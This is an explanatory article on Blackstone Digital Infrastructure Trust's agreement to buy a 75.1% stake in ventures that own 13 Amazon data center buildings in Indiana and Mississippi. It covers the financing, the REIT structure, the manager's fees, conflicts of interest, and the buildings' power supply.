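# Blackstone's purchase of a majority stake in 13 Amazon data centers (November 2026)

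## The deal and the terms needed to follow it

On 11 November 2026, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, a property company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, signed a contract to buy 75.1% of two joint ventures with Amazon Web Services. The ventures will own 13 new data center buildings, nine in northern Indiana and four in Mississippi. Amazon will rent all of them back for an initial term of about 12 years. The trust announced the deal on 16 November and valued the whole portfolio at about $5 billion.

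Amazon Web Services, or AWS, is the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet, using computers housed in data centers. Blackstone is an American investment firm that manages other people's money and describes itself as the world's largest financial investor in data centers and digital infrastructure. The trust, usually known by its stock market symbol BXDC, is one of the investment vehicles Blackstone manages. It first sold shares to the public in May 2026, and this is its first purchase. The trust is the buyer, and the cash comes from the people and funds that bought its shares. A few headlines named Blackstone as the buyer as shorthand.

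### What the $5 billion measures

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust expects to put in $1.9 billion of cash, although many reports read as if it were paying $5 billion. The figures are in its *Form 8-K* (2026), the form on which listed American companies report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing gives $5.0 billion as the gross value of both ventures together. In rounded figures, that total consists of the trust's cash, about $2.5 billion that should come from new mortgages on the buildings, and a $0.6 billion stake that Amazon's affiliates keep.

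The same arithmetic applies to a house. Suppose it is worth $500,000 and has a $250,000 mortgage. One owner pays $190,000 for her share, and the other holds a share worth $60,000. The first owner controls the house and has about three quarters of what is left after the mortgage, but she has not spent $500,000, or even three quarters of that ($375,000).

Amazon does not receive $5 billion either, because the trust's cash and the mortgage money total about $4.4 billion, and the ventures must also pay the transaction costs from that. Amazon keeps the rest of the value as its own stake in the ventures. *BXDC's $5 Billion AWS Deal Runs on $1.9 Billion of Cash*, in the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), made the same correction on 24 November, eight days after the first headlines.

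### When the deal should close

Signing and closing are separate events. Until the deal closes, Amazon still owns the buildings, the trust still has its cash and nobody has drawn on the mortgages. *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres* (Dina, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the trust expected to close in the fourth quarter of 2026. The deal had still not closed on 25 November, when *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion* (Rojas, 2026) reported that it should close before the end of the year.

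Either side may terminate the contract if the deal has not closed by 31 December 2026, unless they extend the date as the contract allows. If one side fails to close when the contract obliges it to, the other may terminate and collect $150 million, but nothing more. That is 3% of the portfolio's value and nearly 8% of the cash the trust plans to invest. The lenders have signed commitment letters for the mortgages, but the letters are conditional, and the trust warns its shareholders that the deal may close on different terms or not at all.

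### The vocabulary of the deal

BXDC is a *real estate investment trust* (REIT), a company that owns property and avoids most corporate tax by paying out nearly all its taxable income to shareholders. An ordinary American company with $100 of taxable profit owes $21 of federal corporate tax before it pays a dividend. A REIT that pays out the whole $100 owes none of that tax, and its shareholders pay tax on what they receive. But a REIT keeps little of its profit, so it usually has to issue new shares or borrow to make a large purchase.

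The tenant in this deal is a *hyperscaler*, the industry's term for a company that runs cloud computing at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta.

The trust is buying into 13 *powered shells*, which are finished buildings with a power connection that the tenant fits out with cooling, electrical equipment and computers. A subheading in *数据中心出表、永久资本入场 黑石与亚马逊50亿美元售后回租局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, translates roughly as "buying the shell, not the chips". The $5 billion does not include the expensive processors that run AI models.

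In a *sale-leaseback*, the owner of a property sells it and immediately rents it back from the buyer. For example, a family might sell its house to an investor and stay on as a tenant, getting cash from the sale but owing rent from then on. Amazon, unlike the family, keeps about a quarter of the property through the joint ventures (companies that two or more parties own together), so it will be both the only tenant and a minority owner of its landlord.

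The leases are *triple net*, so the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. For example, a landlord who charges $1,000 a month for a flat and spends $300 of it on tax, insurance and repairs might charge $700 under a triple-net lease and leave those bills to the tenant. The landlord keeps $700 either way, but if the insurance premium doubles, the tenant pays the increase under the triple-net lease.

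*Net operating income* is rent minus the owner's property costs, before subtracting loan interest or depreciation (the yearly accounting charge for wear and age). In the flat example, it is $700 a month under both leases. With a triple-net lease, the owner has few property costs, so net operating income is close to rent. 金融界 put it at about $350 million a year for the Amazon buildings. That figure is the full income of both ventures, before they pay the lenders' interest and Amazon's share.

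The *capitalization rate*, or cap rate, is a property's net operating income in the first year divided by its price. A house that costs $200,000 and brings in $14,000 a year after costs has a cap rate of 7%. The 13 buildings have the same rate, since $350 million divided by $5.0 billion is 7%. A higher price for the same income means a lower cap rate, so sellers want a low rate and buyers a high one. At a cap rate of 5%, the same $350 million of income would have cost $7 billion. The cap rate doesn't account for how the buyer finances the purchase, so it is not the return that the trust's shareholders will earn. It also covers only the first year, and the rent on these leases rises 2.75% annually, which turns $100 of rent in year one into about $135 in year twelve.

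The loans are *non-recourse mortgages*, which let the lender claim the property but not the owner's other assets. Suppose an owner stops paying a $150,000 loan on a flat that has fallen in value to $120,000. A lender with a non-recourse loan takes the flat and loses the other $30,000, whereas under an ordinary loan it could also claim the owner's savings. In the Amazon deal, the borrowers are subsidiaries of the joint ventures. If the buildings lost most of their value, the trust could lose the $1.9 billion it had put in, but the mortgage lenders would have no general claim on its other property.

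The title of the trust's announcement calls the portfolio *stabilized*, a term property investors use for a building that is finished, leased and earning rent. These buildings are complete and the leases begin at the closing, so the buyer avoids the risk, present with a half-built data center, that construction runs late or no tenant comes.

### The terms in brief

The trust gives all of these figures in its 8-K.

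| Term | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Stake | 75.1% for the trust, 24.9% for Amazon affiliates, in each venture |
| Buildings | 13 new powered shells: 9 in northern Indiana, 4 in Mississippi |
| Power capacity | 647 megawatts for computing equipment |
| Value | $5.0 billion for both ventures in full |
| Trust's cash | $1.9 billion |
| Debt | About $2.5 billion of non-recourse mortgages |
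| Initial cap rate | 7.0% |
| Lease length | 12 years on average, 32 with every extension |
| Yearly rent increase | 2.75% |

The 647 megawatts are the power available to the computers. A data center draws more in total because it also has to run its cooling. The 12 years are a weighted average, so the lease on a particular building could be somewhat shorter or longer, and Dina's "at least 12 years" is a little firmer than the trust's wording. The 32 years include two ten-year renewals, according to secwatch.observer's *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (2026), an automatically generated summary of a second 8-K that the trust filed the same day.

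### Where press reports differ

News reports describe the same property in different ways because the 13 buildings stand on two campuses, and a separate joint venture will hold each campus. *Blackstone приобретет 75% в двух совместных проектах с Amazon на $5 млрд* (2026), from the Russian business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ), refers to 75% of "two joint projects", while The Irish Times' *Blackstone Reit to buy Amazon data centres in $5bn deal* (2026) describes 13 powered shells across two campuses. The 75% is rounded from 75.1%, and Amazon's 25% from 24.9%. That difference of a tenth of a percentage point is worth only about $2.5 million, based on the roughly $2.5 billion that remains after the mortgages.

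Reports differ more on the price. Rojas wrote of a majority stake sold "for roughly $5 billion", but that is the value of the whole, not of the stake. In Spain, the full headline of Economía Digital's *Blackstone compra el 75% de dos centros de datos de Amazon* (2026) gave the figure as 3,200 million, with no currency, and referred to two data centers where there are two campuses. The figure is probably 75.1% of $5 billion converted to euros, since it fits an exchange rate of about $1.17 per euro. It is not what the trust pays, because the calculation leaves out the mortgages. The wording in Pascus's *Blackstone, Amazon Web Services Sign $5B Data Center Deal* (2026) is safer because it gives the size of the deal without saying that anyone pays that amount.

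The sources also disagree about who guarantees the rent. Rojas named AWS, citing the presentation that the trust published with its announcement. In its 8-K, the trust names Amazon.com as the guarantor and its subsidiary Amazon Data Services, Inc. as the tenant. The filing is the better authority, and the difference matters to a lender or a shareholder because a guarantee from the parent company is a claim on all of Amazon, including its shops and advertising, rather than only its cloud business.

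Rojas mentioned in the same article that AWS had broken ground on 12 November on a $7 billion data center project at Wheatfield, Indiana. That project cannot be among the 13 buildings, because the trust had signed the contract for them the day before and describes them all as newly constructed.

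## The buyer: Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust

When BXDC signed the Amazon contract, it had no buildings, only about $2 billion in cash from its share sale and a management agreement that let Blackstone choose what to buy.

### The share sale

BXDC filed publicly in April 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The filing listed only $100 million, according to Renaissance Capital's *Newly-formed data center REIT Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust files* (2026), but early filings often use a placeholder for the real amount. Three days later, CoStar News' *Blackstone launches data center REIT in bet on AI boom* (2026) put the reported goal at about $2 billion.

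On 13 May, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (2026) announced that it was selling 87.5 million shares in its IPO at $20 each. The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors, had 30 days to buy more at the same price, an option banks usually ask for so they can meet extra demand. They used all of it, and Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (2026) reported selling another 13,119,900 shares. Some accounts therefore say the IPO raised $1.75 billion, while others include the extra shares and say $2 billion.

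| Step | Shares | Proceeds at $20 a share |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 87,500,000 | $1,750.0 million |
| Underwriters' option | 13,119,900 | $262.4 million |
| Total | 100,619,900 | $2,012.4 million |

These are gross proceeds, before bank fees and other costs of the sale. Investors in the IPO were also due bonus shares worth 1% of what they put in, so someone who paid $2,000 for 100 shares would end up with 101. The bonus lowers the effective price to $19.80 a share, according to Renaissance Capital's *Newly-formed data center REIT Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust prices $1.75 billion IPO* (2026).

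Blackstone had indicated that it would buy $200 million of the shares, or 11% of the original $1.75 billion. Those 10 million shares are just under 10% of the enlarged total. In August the trust said that Blackstone and its employees together owned 11%, so the employees probably own about 1%.

The trust's IPO was the third-largest by any REIT and the largest by a "blind pool", according to *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Completes Initial Public Offering* (2026), an announcement from Simpson Thacher, the law firm that advised the trust.

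### What a blind pool is

A *blind pool* is a fund that collects investors' money before its managers have chosen what to buy. Investing in one is like giving an agent the money for a house after agreeing on a budget and a kind of neighborhood, but before anyone has looked at houses.

Blackstone could instead have bought some data centers first and then sold shares in the company that owned them. In August, on BXDC's first earnings call, chief financial officer Tony Marone said that a blind pool was faster and would make BXDC the first listed REIT to specialize in stabilized data centers (Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, 2026).

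The trust has broad discretion over the money, according to Quartr's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC) Registration filing summary* (2026), a digest of the prospectus (the document that describes a share sale to investors). The trust expected to invest everything within six to twelve months. Until then, it could keep the money in cash, government securities and similar low-risk holdings. These were unlikely to lose money but earned less than investors could expect from buildings.

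Shareholders in Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust had some protection against a bad purchase. The trust had published criteria for what it would buy, Blackstone had its own money in the shares, and the manager had waived its fees for the first six months. But the criteria are not binding. The trust warns in a note to its *Company Presentation* (2026) that it may buy buildings that meet only some of the criteria, or none.

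Shareholders also have no right to a refund. A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), which also raises money before it buys anything, has to offer shareholders their money back before it completes a purchase. Marone described BXDC's capital as "perpetual", so shareholders who dislike a purchase have to sell their shares on the stock exchange to get their money out.

That can mean a loss even before the trust has spent anything. At some point after early September, Google showed the shares at $17.22, 14% below the IPO price. At that price the trust was worth $1.73 billion, or about 86% of the $2 billion in assets it held at the end of June, nearly all of it cash.

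### The REIT rules and the operating partnership

BXDC intends to qualify as a REIT from its first tax year, 2026. To do so, it has to pass several tests in the federal tax code:

- At least 75% of its assets must be real estate, cash or government securities.
- At least 75% of its gross income must come from real estate, mainly as rent or mortgage interest.
- At least 95% of its gross income must come from those sources or from other interest and dividends.
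- It must pay out at least 90% of its taxable income each year.

The trust's choice of powered shells fits these tests. The buildings count as real estate, and the rent counts as income from real estate. A REIT that filled its buildings with AI processors and sold computing time would risk having too many assets that aren't real estate and too much income that isn't rent. A triple-net lease also helps, because a tenant's payments can stop counting as rent if the landlord provides more than customary services.

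In its first months the trust earned only interest on its cash, which would normally make it fail the 75% income test. But for one year after a REIT sells shares, the tax code treats income from temporarily investing the proceeds as if it came from real estate. For most of BXDC's money, that year ends in May 2027, as does the six-to-twelve-month period in which the trust expected to invest it.

A REIT that pays out only the required 90% owes corporate tax on the rest. After the Amazon deal, BXDC will have little cash left for another purchase, so it will have to borrow or sell new shares to keep growing. If it sells them at $17, the new shareholders will pay less per share than buyers did in May.

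The trust makes all or nearly all its investments through an operating partnership, according to Quartr. This structure is called an *UPREIT* (umbrella partnership REIT). Shareholders own the trust, the trust controls the partnership, and the partnership owns the companies that hold the property.

The extra layer exists mainly to let sellers postpone tax. Suppose a developer spent $100 million on a data center that is now worth $300 million. If she sells it for cash, she owes tax on a $200 million gain. If she contributes it to the partnership in return for units, she can usually postpone the tax until she gives up the units. An UPREIT typically lets her exchange them for cash or shares.

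Amazon holds its 24.9% stake in the two joint ventures, which sit below the operating partnership, and is not taking units in the partnership itself. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust will hold its 75.1% through two subsidiaries, named in its 8-K as Jade IN Member LLC and Jade MS Member LLC, evidently for Indiana and Mississippi.

### Who runs the trust

BXDC has its own board and officers, but a Blackstone company, BX REIT Advisors L.L.C., manages it under contract. Investors call this *external management*. BXDC pays the Blackstone company a fee to choose its investments instead of employing people to do so, as an internally managed company would.

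Nick Pell is the trust's president and chief executive. Blackstone had chosen him by the time of the April filing. According to Blackstone, he was president and chief investment officer of Link Logistics, a warehouse company in its portfolio, from 2019 to 2026. Before that, he was chief investment officer of Gramercy Property Trust, a warehouse REIT that Blackstone bought in 2018.

Pell's experience is therefore mostly in warehouses, where, as with powered shells, the landlord provides the building and the tenant brings the equipment. Mike Forman, the chief investment officer, is the data center specialist and also runs digital infrastructure for Blackstone's real estate business.

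Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's preliminary prospectus gave a 14-person committee the power to approve investments. The committee included Stephen Schwarzman, Blackstone's chairman and co-founder, Jonathan Gray, its president, and Pell and Forman. Nearly all the others held senior posts at Blackstone.

Three members of that committee also sit on the trust's board, including its chair, Katharine Keenan, who runs one of Blackstone's real estate businesses. Most of the directors are independent of Blackstone. The trust also advertises "100% independent committees", but that can only mean the board's committees, since the committee that approves purchases is made up of Blackstone executives.

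### What the manager earns

Marone said on the August call that the base fee starts at 1% of the trust's market value and that the percentage falls as the trust grows. With 100.6 million shares, a share price of $20 gives a market value of $2.01 billion and a base fee of about $20 million a year. At $17.22, the fee would be about $17 million.

The manager can also earn a quarterly incentive fee of 0.25% of market value. It earns the fee only if the share price is above the $20 IPO price and shareholders' total return (dividends plus any rise in the share price) is at least 8% annualized, or roughly 2% for the quarter.

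If a share starts a quarter at $24, pays a 25-cent dividend and ends at $24.30, the return is 55 cents, or 2.3%, so the manager earns the fee. If the 0.25% is a yearly rate, as the 1% appears to be, the fee for that quarter is about $1.5 million. If the share instead rises from $17 to $19, the manager earns no incentive fee despite the much higher return, because the price is still below $20.

These terms tie the manager's pay only partly to the performance of the stock, although the trust presents them as doing so entirely. The base fee shrinks when the share price falls, unlike a fee based on the amount of money raised. But the base fee can also grow when the trust sells new shares, because that raises its market value. If BXDC sold 50 million more shares at $17.22, the base fee would grow by up to $8.6 million a year without any gain for existing shareholders.

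The test for the incentive fee is also based on only one quarter's return. A share that fell from $28 to $22 in the spring and rose to $23 in the summer would pass the test for the summer, even though anyone who had held it since the start of the spring would have lost money.

The fee waiver ran for six months after the IPO, so it ended in mid-November, a few days after the trust signed the Amazon contract. Fees are now accruing while the trust waits for the deal to close.

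### Conflicts of interest

An old objection to external management is that the manager gains from making the company bigger, even when growth doesn't help shareholders. BXDC's main answer is that Blackstone is a large shareholder and would share in any loss. But if the trust overpaid for a building by $100 million, Blackstone's stake of about 10% would take a one-time loss of roughly $10 million. If the trust sold $1 billion of new shares to pay for its purchases, the manager could earn nearly $10 million in extra fees every year.

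Blackstone manages other funds that own data centers. Forman and two other members of the investment committee sit on the boards of QTS and AirTrunk, two data center developers in Blackstone's portfolio. If BXDC bought a building from one of these companies, Blackstone would be on both sides of the sale and might favor the fund that paid Blackstone more. The independent directors are best placed to guard against this because they have no stake in the selling fund. The Amazon deal does not raise this problem because the seller is an outsider.

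It is harder to judge how Blackstone divides deals among its funds. Law360's *Digital Realty Pays $3.5B For Blackstone Data Center Shares* reports the sale of a stake in three Blackstone data centers in northern Virginia, all fully leased to hyperscalers. BXDC says it wants this kind of property, and northern Virginia is the country's largest data center market, but the stake went to another REIT. There may be good reasons, such as price or timing. However, the trust did not explain in its August presentation or call how Blackstone decides which fund gets a deal. Shareholders have to rely on Blackstone's process, and the trust's majority-independent board can do little about properties the trust is never offered.

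### The buying criteria and the Amazon purchase

The trust calls its criteria a "buy box". The table compares the criteria in the August presentation with the Amazon deal. The average price per building and Amazon's credit rating come from secwatch.observer, and the average power capacity is 647 megawatts divided by 13 data centers.

| | What the trust set out to buy | The Amazon purchase |
|---|---|---|
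| Buildings | Newly constructed | Newly constructed |
| Size of each building | $250 million to $1.5 billion or more; 20 to 100 megawatts | On average $385 million and 50 megawatts |
| Location | Primarily "Tier 1" markets | Northern Indiana and Mississippi |
| Tenant | Top investment-grade hyperscalers | Amazon, rated AA |
| Lease | Primarily triple net, 10 to 20 years | Triple net, 12 years on average |
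| Yearly rent increase | 2% to 3% | 2.75% |
| First-year yield | 5.75% to 7% or higher | 7.0% |
| Debt | About 40% of value over the long term | About 50% of value |

The tenant and the lease fit well. *Investment grade* means that a rating agency considers a borrower fairly unlikely to default. S&P, one of the main agencies, has ten investment-grade ratings, and AA is the third-highest. The yield is near the top of the range, and the lease is toward the short end.

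The trust's size range of $250 million to $1.5 billion applies to each building, according to a note to its presentation. The average Amazon building falls within that range, although some buildings could fall below it. CoStar News described the range as purchase prices, and by that measure the $5 billion portfolio is more than three times the upper limit.

The same note assumes a cost of $15 million per megawatt. The Amazon buildings cost about half that, $7.7 million, probably because Amazon supplies the cooling and electrical equipment itself.

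The purchase matches the trust's stated criteria least well on location. The trust defines Tier 1 as large, established primary markets. In its April filing, it named northern Virginia, Ohio, Maryland, Phoenix and Austin among its targets and said it had already reviewed about $25 billion of possible purchases there. The list did not include Indiana or Mississippi.

The trust can argue that Indiana qualifies because it counts northern Indiana as part of the greater Chicago data center market. It makes no similar connection for Mississippi in its 8-K. The word "primarily" leaves room for an exception, but Pell had given a different impression in August, three months before the trust signed the Amazon contract. Ari Klein, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, asked him whether the trust would go beyond Tier 1 markets to do a sale-leaseback with a hyperscaler. Pell answered that it was "very focused"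 on putting the IPO money into the buy box it had laid out.

The trust's debt will also exceed its long-term target of 40%, reaching half the value of its first portfolio. The trust had reserved the right to exceed the target for a time.

In the 8-K, the trust describes the leases as "materially consistent" with the buy box in its prospectus. The figures support that, but the statement covers only the leases, not location or debt.

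The buy box also has no limit on how much the trust may invest with a single tenant. The trust plans to put $1.9 billion into the Amazon ventures, about 94% of what it raised. In the prospectus, it promised a portfolio that would become diversified over time and warned that it might depend on a few tenants and regions. After the closing, it will have one tenant and two campuses. If Amazon did not renew its leases, the trust would have no other rent until it bought something else.

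### Earnings while the money sat in cash

Before the purchase, BXDC's profits came from interest on its cash. It earned $9.3 million in interest between its IPO in mid-May and the end of June. After $0.8 million in fees on an unused $1 billion line of credit and $1.4 million in administrative costs, its net income was $7.1 million.

REITs also report *funds from operations* (FFO), which is net income with depreciation added back. Depreciation lowers a property company's reported profit but uses no cash, so investors often find FFO more useful. BXDC had no buildings to depreciate, so its FFO for the quarter should have equaled its net income. Yet AP (2026) reported FFO of $7.7 million, or 8 cents a share.

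That figure is almost certainly *adjusted* FFO, which also leaves out certain unusual costs. On the August call, Marone reported FFO of 7 cents a share and adjusted FFO of 8 cents, and he attributed the gap mainly to $535,000 in costs for setting up the trust and holding the IPO. Adding those costs to $7.1 million gives about $7.6 million, close to AP's number.

Net income per share was 14 cents, twice FFO per share, because the trust divided the same dollar amount by different share counts. For net income, accounting rules required it to average its share count over the whole quarter, including the weeks before the IPO when it had almost no shares, which gave 50 million. For FFO, it used its average share count after the IPO, 99 million.

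The trust earned net income of $15.6 million, or 15 cents a share, in the third quarter, its first full quarter. That is an annual return of about 3.1% on $2 billion of cash. Without the fee waiver, the trust would have paid a base fee of 1% a year, or between $4 million and $5 million for the quarter, which is close to 30% of the profit.

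## The 13 buildings and their power supply

The 13 buildings have room for 647 megawatts of computing equipment. Amazon will own the computers and most of the machinery that keeps them running. The trust is buying a share of the buildings and of whatever rights to electricity come with them.

### What the 647 megawatts measure

A megawatt is a million watts and measures how fast a building can draw electricity, whereas a household bill counts the total used over a month. One megawatt is roughly the demand of 700 homes, according to CoStar News' *Blackstone launches data center REIT during AI boom*, so 647 megawatts would supply about 450,000 homes.

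The figure is IT capacity, according to 金融界, so it excludes the electricity used for cooling and lighting and the losses in the buildings' wiring and transformers. Engineers measure this overhead with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the total electricity a data center uses divided by the part that reaches the computers. *Amazon*, an entry in Baxtel's online directory of data centers, gives a PUE of 1.14 for a building on Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. At that ratio, the 13 buildings would need about 738 megawatts from the grid when full. The Mississippi buildings may need somewhat more, because hot summers make cooling harder.

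The same ratio reconciles two power figures for New Carlisle. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) reported that the finished campus would draw up to 2.2 gigawatts (2,200 megawatts). *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, by the research group Epoch AI (updated October 2026), projects 1,925 megawatts in early 2028 for the computers alone. Multiplying 1,925 by 1.14 gives about 2,195 megawatts.

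### Who owns each layer

Electricity reaches a data center over high-voltage lines. A substation, a fenced yard of transformers and switches, lowers the voltage and feeds the buildings. Inside, more electrical equipment divides the supply among the rooms. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load until diesel generators start. Nearly all the electricity the servers use turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove as fast as the servers produce it.

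The table shows who is likely to own each layer after the closing.

| Layer | Owner | Who pays when it wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Probably the joint ventures | Land does not wear out; Amazon pays the property tax |
| Shell (foundations, walls, roof) | Joint ventures | Amazon for upkeep; the lease decides who pays for a full replacement |
| High-voltage lines | Utility | Utility, which recovers the cost from its customers |
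| Substation | Utility, Amazon or the joint ventures | Usually the owner |
| Backup generators and batteries | Probably Amazon | Probably Amazon |
| Cooling | Probably Amazon | Amazon |
| Servers and network equipment | Amazon | Amazon |

The rows for the shell and the servers are based on the deal's published terms. The other rows are less certain because they are based mainly on how powered shells usually work.

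It is unclear whether Amazon or the landlord must replace a worn-out roof or repair a cracked foundation. A triple-net lease makes the tenant pay for upkeep, but some such leases leave structural repairs to the landlord. The difference may not matter in the first 12 years of a new building, but it could if Amazon stays for 32, since many commercial roofs last only 20 to 30 years.

Global Energy Monitor's *Project Rainier power station*, which draws on state air permits, lists Amazon Data Services as the sole owner of the on-site backup power units at New Carlisle. This Amazon subsidiary will also rent the 13 buildings. But the entry describes ownership before any sale, so it doesn't show what Amazon would keep afterward.

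The sources disagree about whether the sale includes the cooling. 金融界 lists it with the buildings and the power connection as part of what Amazon is selling. Dina uses the usual meaning of a powered shell, which leaves the cooling to Amazon. That also fits the low price of these buildings for their capacity. However, the New Carlisle campus and many other Amazon data centers have no external cooling infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. Where air intakes and fans are part of the walls, some of the cooling could pass to the new owner with the building.

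Wherever the exact line between Amazon's property and the trust's falls, Amazon will have far more money in its equipment than the trust and its lenders have in the buildings. Hyperscalers often invest two to three times a project's original cost in their own equipment, according to CoStar News. Applying that ratio to the portfolio's $5.0 billion value gives $10 billion to $15 billion of equipment.

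The amount could be higher for buildings full of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had cost $39.3 billion by October 2026, including the chips, for 1,037 megawatts of computing. At the same cost per megawatt, 647 megawatts would cost about $24.5 billion, and the shells would account for a fifth of that.

This spending gives Amazon a strong reason to stay while the equipment is useful. It is weaker evidence about what Amazon will do in year 12, because servers usually last about five or six years. By then Amazon will have replaced the original machines at least once, and it can time a replacement to coincide with a move.

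### Where the nine Indiana buildings might be

The trust did not name the two campuses in its announcement. The nine Indiana buildings are most likely in New Carlisle, a small town west of South Bend, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

Amazon already has a large group of finished buildings there. SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025) reported in October 2025 that the first part had opened. Project Rainier is a computer cluster that AWS built for Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then. The site was 1,200 acres of farmland, according to Converge Digest, and AWS put up seven buildings there in less than a year and filled them with nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 AI chips.

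The campus has since grown in two places, each with nine buildings in its current phase:

- On the north campus, seven buildings are running and the last two should follow in the first half of 2027. Four of the nine went into service in 2025.
- On the south campus, AWS has finished all nine. In November 2026 it expected to start running eight of them within weeks and the last one early the next year, according to Baxtel.

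The south campus fits the trust's description better because all nine of its buildings are new and finished. The north campus also has the right number of buildings, but two were not ready when the trust signed.

The power figures are consistent with the match but do not confirm it. An earlier satellite review by Epoch AI showed roofs on buildings 17 and 18, with generators and cooling still under construction around them, and bare ground where buildings 19 to 32 will stand. If the 1,037 megawatts in October covered all 18 buildings, the average was about 58 megawatts each. Nine buildings of that size would account for about 520 of the trust's 647 megawatts, leaving about 32 for each of the four in Mississippi. Those four would be smaller than average but within the trust's range of 20 to 100 megawatts.

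Epoch AI's capacity figure is uncertain. The group calls the campus operational at 1,037 megawatts, but Baxtel reports only seven buildings running in November, which would use about 406 megawatts at 58 megawatts each. Epoch AI works partly from satellite images, and a building can look finished from above before its computers are running.

The match is open to doubt because Amazon announced other sites in northern Indiana in November 2025. It built seven buildings at New Carlisle in less than a year, so it could have finished some at those other sites by the time it signed with the trust. The number nine may also be a coincidence, especially if Amazon tends to build in groups of that size.

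If the nine buildings are on the south campus, the trust signed for them before Amazon had switched on their computers. They would still count as stabilized, because Amazon owes rent from the closing whether or not the computers are running. Anthropic would probably be the main user of the computers, but Amazon is the tenant and would still owe the rent if Anthropic moved its work elsewhere.

According to secwatch.observer, the trust describes northern Indiana as the fastest-growing submarket of greater Chicago. New Carlisle is roughly 60 miles from central Chicago in a straight line across Lake Michigan. That distance matters little for training AI models, because a training run can go for weeks without responding to users. It matters more for services that must respond to nearby customers within a few milliseconds, and for a landlord hoping to find a second tenant among companies that want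 to be in Chicago itself.

### Amazon's building programs in the two states

The trust's buildings are a small part of what Amazon has announced in Indiana and Mississippi.

| Place | Announced investment | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Madison County, Mississippi | $10 billion | Announced January 2024 |
| St. Joseph County, Indiana (New Carlisle) | $11 billion | Announced 2024; first buildings opened 2025 |
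| New campuses in northern Indiana | $15 billion | Announced November 2025 |
| Warren County, Mississippi | $3 billion | Announced November 2025 |
| Wheatfield, Indiana | $7 billion | Construction began 12 November 2026 |

Amazon said in November 2025 that the $15 billion was in addition to the $11 billion for St. Joseph County and would add 2.4 gigawatts of data center capacity. That is more than three times the capacity of the trust's 13 buildings. The three Indiana sums add up to $33 billion, the total Rojas gave for Amazon's program in northern Indiana, so the Wheatfield investment seems to be separate from the $15 billion.

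The Wheatfield site, which is separate from the trust's purchase, covers 304 acres in Jasper County. The county commissioners approved development agreements for it in June, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Amazon breaks ground on $7B Wheatfield data center campus* (2026).

Announced sums don't reliably predict a campus's final cost. Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle alone, $39.3 billion, is higher than Amazon's figure for all of northern Indiana. The cost of chips probably explains much of the gap, since an announced construction budget may not include every generation of equipment the company later installs.

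Amazon's older program in Mississippi consists of two campuses in Madison County, just north of Jackson. The Warren County project, near Vicksburg, is much newer. The trust's four buildings are therefore more likely to be in Madison County, but this inference is based only on dates and is weaker than the case for New Carlisle.

### How the campuses get electricity

Baxtel lists Indiana Michigan Power as the utility for both the north and south campuses at New Carlisle. If the trust's nine buildings are there, that company supplies them.

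Indiana's utility regulator approved standard terms for Indiana Michigan Power's large new customers in February 2025, after a settlement in which Amazon took part. Under these terms, a customer commits to at least 12 years of service after an initial period in which its demand grows. Each month it must pay capacity charges on at least 80% of the capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less. The rule discourages companies from reserving more than they need and protects other customers if a data center closes early. Amazon may have signed its first contracts for New Carlisle before the regulator approved these terms, so they may not apply to every building there.

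A different utility, the Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO), will supply Amazon's newer Indiana campuses under an agreement with Amazon. NIPSCO's parent company, NiSource, plans to build two gas-fired plants of about 1,300 megawatts each and 400 megawatts of batteries, largely to serve Amazon. None of this equipment is for New Carlisle, so if the nine buildings are there, a BXDC shareholder cannot use these plans to judge their power supply.

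Entergy Mississippi is the utility in Madison County and the only company allowed to sell electricity to retail customers in its territory, so Amazon could not switch to a competitor there. Amazon could not switch from Indiana Michigan Power either, because Indiana also gives each electric utility an exclusive territory.

### Who keeps the power if Amazon leaves

The right to draw a certain amount of electricity usually comes from a contract between the utility and the customer that pays the bill. For these buildings, that customer is probably Amazon Data Services, since a triple-net tenant normally buys its own power. The landlord could therefore own a building with a working substation beside it and still have no right to the electricity that Amazon used.

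If Amazon left, a campus's power supply would depend on whether Amazon could transfer that contract to the joint venture or the next tenant. If it could, the campus would remain a working data center site. If a 500-megawatt contract ended instead, the utility might promise that power to another customer, and the venture would have to apply as a new customer. The existing lines and transformers would shorten the wait but would not guarantee a supply. Utilities often keep these contracts' terms confidential.

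Global Data Center Hub argues that the value of the buildings after the first 12 years depends on their power contracts, and makes this the main condition on the trust's purchase. 金融界 is more optimistic about the same scarcity, noting that new high-voltage lines in the United States take about ten years on average and that the wait for a substation can last several years. It therefore regards grid access as the real value behind the 647 megawatts, and expects tenants to keep queuing for the shells as long as the grid is short of capacity.

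That argument holds only if the access stays with the buildings. If it belongs to Amazon, scarcity strengthens Amazon's position at lease renewal, because the ventures would have less to offer other tenants. Amazon has some reason to cooperate with a transfer because of its 24.9% stake, but it would receive only about a quarter of the benefit.

### Electricity bills, water and taxes

The main local worry about data centers in Indiana is that they will raise other people's electricity bills. A utility that builds a power plant normally recovers the cost from its customers over several decades. A new data center can lower everyone else's bills if it pays more than the extra cost of serving it, because it then covers part of what the utility already spends on its network. But if the utility builds a plant that lasts 30 years and the data center leaves after 15, other customers may have to pay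 the rest of the plant's cost.

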